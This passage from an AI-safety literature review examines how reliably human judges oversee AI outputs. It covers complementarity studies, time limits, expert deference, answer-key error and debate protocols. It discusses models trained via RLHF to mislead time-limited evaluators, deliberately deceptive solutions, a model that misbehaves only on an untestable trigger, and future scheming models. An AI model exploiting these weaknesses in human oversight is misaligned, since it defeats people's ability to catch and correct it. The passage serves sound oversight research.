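Recchia and colleagues stressed that their results apply to simple forms of help and to judges without specialist knowledge. They did not test multi-round debate, for example.

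### Showing evidence without a verdict

Judges might rely on a model less blindly if they saw the evidence it found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Judges decided whether each of 1,918 sentences from real responses by Gemini, the company's AI model, was factually accurate. The assisting model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave its own verdict.

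Complementarity means people and a model make different mistakes, so a good combination can be more accurate than either. Here the model alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual judges 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided judges was right 71.3%. Using the judges' votes for these sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

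The researchers then gave separate groups of judges different parts of the assistant's output. These are the results for individual judges on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

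Search results and quotations improved judges' accuracy when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped judges more when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong, so the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Showing two opposing sets of reasoning, as in a short debate, prevented the harm but also removed the benefit.

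A model that reaches a wrong verdict can still provide useful quotations, since it may have found the right source and misread it. This could explain why evidence did no harm when the model was wrong. For the same reason, splitting the results by whether the model's verdict was right doesn't show how judges would respond to misleading evidence.

When a larger group of judges used the search results and quotations, combining their votes with the model's verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because many of these judges could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised judges without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

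By that stage, quotations no longer improved the judges' accuracy, and the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, significantly reduced it. Help that works for a group of judges can therefore become useless or harmful as they improve.

### Newer experiments on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence about a question, judges saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

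Judges improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, about two thirds of the total gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. A second method divided each question into smaller tasks and gave people the ones the model was least confident about. This helped with some factual questions but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues thought it failed there because the smaller tasks were about the subject of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

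*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer loss of human corrections. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, recognising deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

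In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers in random order, with reasons but without its confidence. In another, Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares each condition with the answers the same model gave on its own. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the other figures.

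| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but groups that had it corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. Sonnet's suggestions reduced corrections by a similar amount without raising overall accuracy. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, judges who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. They couldn't see the ranking, so the reasons given for each answer may have led them to the wrong one. These results are less encouraging than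 those of the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where arguments for both answers helped on the questions that the model got wrong.

Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random. Differences between the participants could explain some of the results. When working alone, the models also used web search for some factual questions, but they gave advice without it, so their advice on an item didn't always match the solo answer used in the comparison.

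The robot task shows how following a model can look like a change in strictness. Without help, groups rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. They rejected 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Sonnet was itself lenient. On one set of clearly specified tasks, it accepted 48 unsafe tasks that unaided groups refused, and refused only two that they accepted. Judges who copied a lenient adviser would become more lenient on average, even if they had not decided to demand less evidence.

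Shi and colleagues also tried to preserve people's corrections by choosing, for each item, between the judges' verdict and the model's. On 12.7% of all items, unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But nobody knows in advance which items these are. The researchers tested rules for choosing on 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, half with unaided judges and half with judges helped by a model. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

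### Agreement through insight or shared deference

Help can make judges agree more often because they all notice the same flaw or because they all follow the same mistaken adviser. Suppose two judges assess 20 unacceptable answers and, without help, each independently rejects half. An adviser then either points out the flaws in 16 answers or wrongly endorses those 16. Both judges follow the advice and judge the other four as before. In either case, they agree on an average of 18 answers, up from 10 without help.

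| | Both reject | Judges disagree | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Adviser identifies 16 flaws | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Adviser endorses 16 bad answers | 1 | 2 | 17 |

Agreement rises from 50% to 90% in both cases, but the judges jointly accept one bad answer in the first and 17 in the second. Researchers can't tell which outcome occurred from the agreement rate alone. They need an answer key, verdicts from several judges with and without help, and a record of whether the adviser was right on each item.

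An example from Shi and colleagues shows that judges who see a model's suggestions can all agree on the wrong verdict. A trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips. According to the answer key, the message was not deceptive because it disclosed the tips' role. All three unaided judges gave this answer. Three other judges saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included both possible answers, and all three called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided judges.

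Help can also lead judges to different answers. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini gave three judges different starting facts, and they reached three different wrong answers. Gemini's own final answer, which the judges did not see, was correct.

To measure how far human and model mistakes overlap, Shi and colleagues defined excess joint error:

$$C_{\text{err}} = P(\text{both wrong}) - P(\text{judges wrong}) \times P(\text{model wrong})$$

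The measure is zero if judges and the model make mistakes independently. From the figures above, it was about 9 percentage points for unaided groups and Sonnet (22.0% − 13.0%) and about 14 points with Sonnet's suggestions (27.6% − 13.3%). But it would also increase if help improved verdicts on items the model got right and left the rest unchanged. The fall in corrections from 36.7% to 20.6% is therefore better evidence that judges adopted the model's mistakes.

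Jain and colleagues can also distinguish insight from deference, because they compared judges with and without help separately for the model's right and wrong verdicts. Judges made more errors when they saw the model's wrong verdicts and reasoning, which points to deference. Quotations helped judges without a matching harm, which is more consistent with insight. Xu and colleagues can make the same comparison, but they had few difficult questions, so the effect of wrong advice remains uncertain. McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs, and Saunders and colleagues used deliberately misleading summaries. Both allow a different check, because when judges agree that a known flaw is present, they are right. Bowman and colleagues report overall accuracy, which can't separate insight from deference.

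In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the spread of scores suggests that judges in the group without research suggestions tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. If each verdict had an independent 74% chance of being right, scores on 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, but the actual figure was four. GPT-4's answers could have caused this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty between the questions. Separating these explanations would require comparing the judges' agreement on each question with agreement among people who never saw GPT-4's answers, and the study had only ten such people.

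## Effects of time limits and expertise

Critiques and advice can partly make up for a judge's lack of expertise. An overseer could also recruit an expert judge or allow more time. Most oversight experiments fix the judge's expertise and time limit in advance, so it is often hard to tell whether a wrong verdict came from too little time or too little knowledge.

### Reading a passage in 45 seconds

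The clearest comparison of people with and without a time limit comes from the creation of *QuALITY* (2021), a set of reading questions that Michael and colleagues and several other debate researchers used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues paid 22 writers to read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. Most of the writers had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching.

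Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, but they saw the passage for only 40 seconds and then had five seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole passage without a time limit before answering. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 annotators, so the timed readers were no less skilled than the untimed ones.

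The timed readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The untimed readers matched the answer key 91.2% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped set the key. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 questions to new readers whose votes did not count towards the key. The majority vote of three such readers matched the key on 93.5% of questions. The untimed readers also earned a larger bonus than the timed readers for each correct answer (50 cents, compared with 20). Neither the bonus nor the key could plausibly account for most of the gap of more than 40 percentage points between the timed and untimed readers.

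Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers settled on an answer and considered the question clear. By this definition, 3,360 of the 6,737 questions were hard.

The definition of a hard question builds in a time effect, because at least three of the five timed readers must have answered it incorrectly. Timed accuracy can therefore be at most 40% on hard questions, while on easy ones it must be at least 60%. The difference was much smaller among the new untimed readers, whose majority votes matched the key on 89.1% of hard questions and 97.0% of easy ones.

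Part of the recorded difficulty is also luck. If every timed reader has a 50% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly, about half of these questions will be classed as hard because three or more of the five readers happened to get them wrong. Recorded accuracy on that half will average 31%, but five new timed readers would again be right 50% of the time.

If researchers use only the hard questions and give judges little or no time with the text, the judges will start from a low score, since those questions were chosen because people in roughly that position got them wrong. Help can then improve their verdicts more than it could on ordinary questions. Switching to the easy questions would not remove the problem entirely, because the writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each clear question that most timed readers got wrong, and so were trying to write hard questions throughout.

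Timed accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues attribute the rise to better ways of searching the text, but they also dropped some weaker annotators, which may explain part of it. The same question was therefore more likely to be classed as hard if people checked it early in the project.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

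In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people with limited time accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF training. The models were small and from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of evaluators.

In the reading task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to assess a model's answer to a QuALITY question. They saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 students but kept only those who did adequately in a training phase, so the error rates come from a selected group.

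The reading model was trained twice, once with a reward based on human judgments of this task and once with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and training reward | Accuracy of verdicts, before → after training | False acceptance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
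| Programming | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only the roughly 100 questions per comparison that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, although the increases are larger than that.

Evaluators reported their confidence in steps of 25 percentage points, and Wen and colleagues counted an answer as accepted only if confidence was above 50%, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. An evaluator who always answered "not sure" would have had a false acceptance rate of zero but would also have rejected every correct answer. Some of the rise in false acceptances could come from evaluators who would earlier have said they were unsure but now accepted the answer. An overseer who acts only on confident approval would still accept more bad answers as a result.

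Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had put less effort into judging the trained model's output. In the reading task, people used the full three minutes in both conditions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading comparisons and for 90% of the programmers, so the overall increase was not due to a few gullible people.

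The check on reading time is weaker than it looks. If everyone uses all the time available, their reading times show that the limit was binding, but not whether they needed more time or read less carefully within it. Wen and colleagues did not have anyone assess the same answers without a limit, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the errors extra time would have prevented. They also acknowledged that they had not compared evaluators of different ability.

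Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the explanation for the increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, they added that they did not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

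The criticism is about how ordinary RLHF affects models. The evaluators assessed real outputs, so their verdicts still show how people performed on those outputs in three or ten minutes. The figures from before training don't depend on the disputed step. In those figures, experienced readers who had the passage in front of them accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers.

### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

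In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used an even shorter limit to measure how easy a model's reasoning is to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school maths problem, without a calculator or scratch paper. Contractors who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read so far.

Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the initial model, which had seen many human-written derivations. After the researchers trained the model solely to reach correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The decline was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a checker is most useful.

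Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Over successive rounds, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved, and by the end they did as well as on the initial model's solutions. The result is based on 15,983 verdicts. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and limited each contractor to four hours of work to reduce practice and fatigue.

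There is much less evidence about solutions written to deceive. Contractors became worse at judging them over the rounds of training, but this finding comes from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they could have grown tired or more practised. Kirchner and colleagues called the pilot potentially flawed.

The time limit in the main experiment stayed at 45 seconds while the solutions changed, which can produce very different error rates. Suppose a contractor can check six lines in that time and accepts any solution in which they have found no fault. If one line is wrong and is equally likely to be anywhere, the contractor will miss it 40% of the time in a ten-line solution and 70% of the time in a 20-line solution.

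These misses are all false acceptances because this contractor assumes that unread lines are correct. A contractor who rejected every solution they hadn't finished reading would instead reject some good ones. A time limit can therefore make judges look lenient or strict depending on what they do when time runs out, so experimenters need to tell them which error is worse.

Debate did not help time-limited judges in an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022). The time limit isn't the only possible explanation, because those debates also had only two turns, whereas Michael and colleagues let their judges continue.

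### People who stop early

Giving judges more time helps only if they use it to look for errors. Even in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a small penalty for each extra round gave judges a reason to stop. People who use AI systems in their own work often have stronger reasons to stop. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants adjusted how closely they checked an AI's output according to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. By these accounts, people partly set their own time limits, though the evidence is self-reported and includes no measured error rate.

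Faster checks aren't necessarily better either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Higher confidence may be one reason they didn't use the time they saved to check again.

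The same studies found that users' criteria for correctness were subjective and changed. When that happens, extra time might even lower agreement between two judges, because each has longer to refine a different idea of an acceptable result.

### Teachers reviewing a wrong grade

An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece shows that experts can leave an error uncorrected even when they have all the information they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each teacher a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested grade was too harsh for work with four correct answers, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient for work with one, where it was 2.

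The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be three points away from the fair grade.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

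When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought the harsh one came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The label matters less than the error that remained under either label. On average, the teachers' grades were still off by roughly half to two thirds of the original mistake. Lenient grades led to larger errors than harsh ones under both labels, although the paper stresses deference to harsh AI grades.

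An average distance of 1.5 doesn't show how many teachers failed to correct the grade. Every teacher might have corrected half of the mistake, or half of the teachers might have corrected all of it while the others kept the 5. The false acceptance rate would be 50% only in the second case. Some teachers may also have had reasons to depart from the "fair" grade, since several commented that a grade should take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

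Goulas and colleagues attributed over half of the effect of the AI label to teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

The effect of the AI label was statistically significant among teachers with a postgraduate degree and those confident with technology, but not among the others. The differences between these groups were uncertain, so the experiment is not good evidence that more education causes more deference. It also offers little support for the idea that better-educated experts are immune to it.

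The experiment had no comparison group of non-teachers, so it measures whether experts defer to a label, not whether expertise improves verdicts. The list of correct and incorrect answers made the task so easy that a careful non-expert could also have found the fair grade.

### Experts with harder errors to find

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted unmarked mistakes in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so their false acceptance rate was 56% and their false rejection rate was 10%.

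These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about −0.7, which is a lenient threshold. With a threshold halfway between the two groups, the same ability would make both error rates about 29%. The experts rated how far they agreed with the AI, and the researchers set the threshold by counting a score of 2 or less as catching a mistake.

After seeing the AI's ratings, the experts changed their own only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong. The teachers saw the suggested grade before giving their own, and their grades stayed close to it. Judges might defer less if they commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

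Experts can also give a model's advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Additional information about a case's context did improve their performance. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' judges benefited more safely from quotations than from a model's verdict. The radiologists' results suggest that experts too gain more from evidence than from a second opinion.

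### When experts write the answer key

Researchers usually need experts, or people with plenty of time, to write the answer key, so these people's mistakes limit what an experiment can measure.

QuALITY's answer key comes from a majority vote of the untimed readers and the question's writer. The majority disagreed with the writer on about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues also discarded almost 12% of the questions because the readers reached no majority or did not find them clear. On the remaining hard questions, the majority of three new readers disagreed with the key 10.9% of the time. These readers were careful and had no time limit, so some of the disagreements are probably mistakes in the key. The implied agreement of about 89% is based on only about 160 hard questions, but it is close to the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated from their debaters' opinions.

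In the programming task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average, that people had written without a time limit. If a program passed every test but had a bug, an evaluator who rejected it for that bug would be scored as making a false rejection.

For more specialised judgments, the answer key may be only expert opinion. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctoral-level training assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted research on feasibility, credibility and consistency. They used the same written rubric and did not know how each piece had been produced. The average kappa between pairs of assessors was 0.67.

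If two experts with that kappa gave yes-or-no verdicts on a set in which half the items were acceptable, they would agree on 83.5% of the items. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 91% of the time, so an answer key written by one such expert would be wrong on about 9% of items. A key based on the majority verdict of three would be wrong on about 2%.

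If *a* is a judge's real accuracy and *k* is the share of errors in the key, and the two make their mistakes independently, the judge's measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

$$a(1-k) + (1-a)k$$

If the answer key is wrong on 9% of questions (*k* = 9%), a perfect judge would score 91%, and one who is actually right 80% of the time would score about 75%. Nobody could use this key to show that a judge's error rate is below 1%, however many questions the judge answered.

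Mistakes in the answer key make judges look less accurate than they are if the judges don't share them, and more accurate if they do. If the judge and the expert who wrote the key are wrong about the same 9% of items, the judge will score 100%. People trained in the same field may well share misconceptions, so an expert judge scored against an expert key could look more accurate than a non-expert partly for this reason. Only other specialists can recheck a specialised key, whereas almost anyone with enough time can check the key for a reading task against the text.

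### Comparing time with expertise

These experiments suggest that more time helps when judges can find and understand the evidence themselves, and that expertise matters when they can't. In QuALITY, for example, the answer is in a passage that an ordinary careful reader can understand, and removing the time limit raised accuracy from about 48% to about 91%.

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, several weeks of online research did not make up for the freelancers' lack of specialist knowledge. The study can't show how much better specialists would have done, because none answered the same questions under the same conditions.

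Other results fit the rule less well. The improvement of QuALITY's timed readers suggests that skill can matter even when the evidence is within reach. If they learned to search better, practice partly made up for the short time limit. Expertise also doesn't make up for missing evidence. The doctors in the HealthBench analysis disagreed much more often when a question left out relevant context, and the radiologists did better when they received more context. The teachers had both expertise and evidence, but much of the error remained.

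Comparing studies is a poor way to separate the effects of time limits and expertise. Wen and colleagues' programmers made fewer errors than their readers, at least before training. But the programmers had ten minutes instead of three, had technical training, and could run tests, so any of these could explain the difference. Recchia and colleagues likewise changed the time limit, participants, model and internet access between their two studies.

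Comparing two studies can be misleading even when they use the same reading questions. Wen and colleagues gave people four times as long with the passage as Pang and colleagues gave their timed readers. One way to allow for lucky guesses is to divide a group's lead over chance by the largest possible lead. By this measure, Pang's timed readers, who had four options, scored 31%, while Wen's readers, who had two, scored between 14% and 18% before the model's training. The longer reading time presumably did not make people worse, and the studies differed in other ways. Wen's readers also saw a model's argument, which was often for the wrong answer. Their alternatives were the most tempting ones, and "not sure" counted as a rejection.

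A direct test would have experts and non-experts assess the same answers, with a short time limit for half of each group and a long one for the other half. If the rule is right, extra time should help both groups on questions about a text they can all understand, but should mainly help the experts on questions where recognising the evidence takes training. The researchers would have to sort the questions into these two kinds beforehand. Otherwise, they could explain any improvement by saying that the judges must have been able to recognise the evidence.

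## What the measured error rates imply for the assumed predicate

The judges in these experiments all made mistakes, whatever their time limits and expertise. How much this matters to a theoretical proposal depends on how the proposal uses their verdicts. An error rate that does little harm when a person checks one disputed claim can ruin an argument that needs twenty correct verdicts in a row.

### Wrong answers among the accepted ones

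In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers. They were right in 74% of the 96 sessions, so if half the consultants were honest, the judges must have accepted about 88% of the correct answers and rejected about 12%.

Anyone relying on these judges would want to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong. That depends on how many of the proposed answers were wrong in the first place:

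| Wrong answers among those proposed | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% |

In the middle row, 50 of the 100 proposed answers are wrong and 50 are correct. The judges accept 20 of the wrong answers and 44 of the correct ones, so 20 of the 64 accepted answers are wrong.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.40/0.88, or about 0.45, whatever the starting odds. The figure in the first row is therefore low mostly because the expert was already right 90% of the time. The false acceptance rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from about 48 dishonest consultancies. Its 95% confidence interval is 26% to 54%, which would put the figure in the middle row anywhere between 23% and 38%.

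Some judges are much worse at screening out wrong answers. In the COVID-19 consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges accepted 71% of the wrong answers and 86% of the correct ones. If half the answers were wrong, 45% of those they accepted would be wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* provides a more recent figure, from people supervising AI agents that write software. Each of its 36 participants had two tasks with a "silent" rather than blatant defect. Participants resolved the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so 61% of these tasks overall ended with the defect unresolved. This isn't quite a false acceptance rate, because some participants may have noticed a defect and failed to fix it.

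Hubinger's oversight condition requires the overseer to reject every model that is unacceptable but not catastrophic, such as a harmless model that isn't myopic, so accepting even one violates it. He suggested a buffer several training steps wide, which would give the overseer more than one chance to notice a problem. If errors were independent, an overseer who missed 40% of unacceptable models would miss five in a row only 1% of the time. But a model changes little from one step to the next, so an overseer who missed the problem once would probably miss it again.

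### Arguments that need many judgments

If a conclusion depends on twenty independent judgments that are each 95% reliable, all twenty will be right only 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of making no mistakes, the judge would have to be right on 99.7% of questions. At the 84% accuracy of Michael and colleagues' debate judges, the chance of twenty correct verdicts is 3%. These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly across arguments. If they cluster in a few arguments, more arguments will contain none.

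One way to avoid the problem is to ask for fewer judgments. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to count a verifier's queries, the verifier checks only the step that Bob disputes. A person who got 5% of these checks wrong, but always read Bob's choice of step correctly, would misjudge about 5% of debates, however long the computation was. The other steps need no human check because Bob has an incentive to object to a bad one. The protocol therefore relies on Bob to find the flaw, since the verifier won't see it otherwise.

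*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also asks for one human judgment per debate, but it runs the debate many times. In its main example, Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says that 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive. If she says 66 and the majority doesn't support the assumption, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. The debate then continues about the claim he picked.

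After three rounds like this, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of having followed a lie in every round. It takes about 190 runs to be 95% sure of catching a lying Alice at least once, and each run can end with a human verdict. This isn't a problem in the theorem, because human verdicts are correct by definition. But if one failed run is enough to defeat Alice, and a real judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would survive all 190 runs only 15% of the time.

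The organisers could count failures instead of stopping at the first. If the judge is wrong on 5% of claims in either direction, an honest Alice would fail 5% of her runs and a dishonest one about 6.4%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error each way would take about 3,000 judgments. Asking only one question per run limits false acceptances, but over repeated runs errors accumulate again, this time as false rejections.

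The other option is to use arguments that still hold when some of the judge's answers are wrong. With twenty independent judgments that are each 95% reliable, an argument that tolerates any two mistakes succeeds 92% of the time, and one that tolerates any five succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Tolerating a few mistakes doesn't help if the judge has a misconception that affects most of the twenty questions.

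### Majority votes

If judges are wrong 16% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 6.9% of the time. The gain is smaller if the judges share some errors. The right-hand column of this table assumes that every judge is wrong on the same 8% of items and makes independent mistakes on the rest, with each judge's total error rate still at 16%.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 8% of errors shared |
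|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 8% |

In the second case, the error rate stays at or above 8% no matter how many judges are added. Two additional judges still help, but adding more than that helps little.

The 8% is an illustration, but Michael and colleagues' analysis of their judges' mistakes suggests that it may be realistic for a panel reading the same debate. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. That is about 7% of all debates, and everyone on a panel would be missing the same evidence. Some might still guess correctly. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, which another judge might well have noticed. (A verdict could have several causes.)

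Giving each judge a separate debate on the same question might make their errors more independent. Michael and colleagues ran more than one debate on some questions, and results varied about as much within a question as overall. If all judges had shared an error on 8% of the questions, the variance within questions would have been about 0.07, whereas the measured variance was 0.15. But there were only about 1.45 debates per question, so this evidence is limited. These judges also had no prior beliefs about the stories. On questions like those that Carro and colleagues wrote to match a false belief, a new debate would not remove the main source of shared error.

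### What an experiment can establish

A measured error rate can be compared with a theoretical bound only if both concern the same kind of error. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that when two consultants agree, the judge adopts their answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{agr}}$, and that when they disagree, the judge picks one of their two answers with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{dis}}$. Both epsilons are very small, but they limit how often the judge departs from the consultants, not how often the judge is wrong. For example, a judge who met the first condition perfectly would accept every wrong answer on which the consultants agreed.

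When a condition concerns correctness and covers every possible case, one clear counterexample refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it. Even after 3,000 correct verdicts in a row, a judge's real error rate could plausibly be 0.1%, or 1,000 mistakes in a million verdicts. A counterexample must also involve the judge and criterion that the condition specifies. When people believed a dishonest consultant about a science-fiction story, their mistakes didn't refute Hubinger's condition, which concerns an overseer with tools for examining a model. But those mistakes do make it harder to assume that such an overseer would never be fooled.

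An assumption about the share of errors is easier to test, but only for questions like those in the sample. As Irving pointed out, trained debaters may produce very different questions. To apply the measured error rate to their debates, researchers would need to know how much training changed how often each question comes up. If no question came up more than five times as often in the trained debates as in the sample, a 1% error rate could rise to 5% at most, but if some questions became a hundred times as common, the original 1% would give no limit. This change is difficult to measure because debaters write in ordinary language, and the exact same question may never come up twice.

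The student debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment argued well, but nobody had trained them over millions of debates to find their judges' weaknesses. The researchers noted that there might be strong dishonest strategies their debaters didn't discover. The 16% error rate could therefore be too low for systems trained to win, or too high, since better honest debaters would make better use of the evidence.

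Verdicts on answers are even weaker evidence about verdicts on models. Suppose an overseer judges individual answers perfectly and accepts a model if 50 sampled answers are all acceptable. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 1% of the time would pass 61% of these tests. Sampling 300 answers would reduce that to 5%. But the overseer would always wrongly accept a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody could include that input in the test.

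Testing overseers on models would require models whose properties are known. Researchers could train some models with deliberate flaws and see whether overseers find the flaws. However, this would test overseers only on flaws that researchers know how to create, and flaws that arise on their own might look different.

### Experts who disagree about the parts

Many oversight proposals break a difficult judgment into easier ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this may not remove the difficulty. They consider a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next model is safe, and people assess the results. One part might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Current protocols rely on one person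 being able to judge each part clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some parts.

This argument is about future research, and they did not measure such disagreement. HealthBench offers a partial comparison, since OpenAI had already split the assessment of each response into separate criteria before doctors applied them. The doctors still disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had one right verdict, they must have been wrong at least 11% of the time on average. Five independent judgments with that error rate would all be right about 55% of the time.

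Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. That isn't enough when every part has to be judged correctly. If people judge the whole task correctly 70% of the time, and it splits into five parts with independent errors, they need to judge each part correctly about 93% of the time to match that. Debate doesn't require such high accuracy on each part, because people judge only the disputed one. Making the parts easier to judge then does improve the result, as long as the opponent disputes the flawed part.

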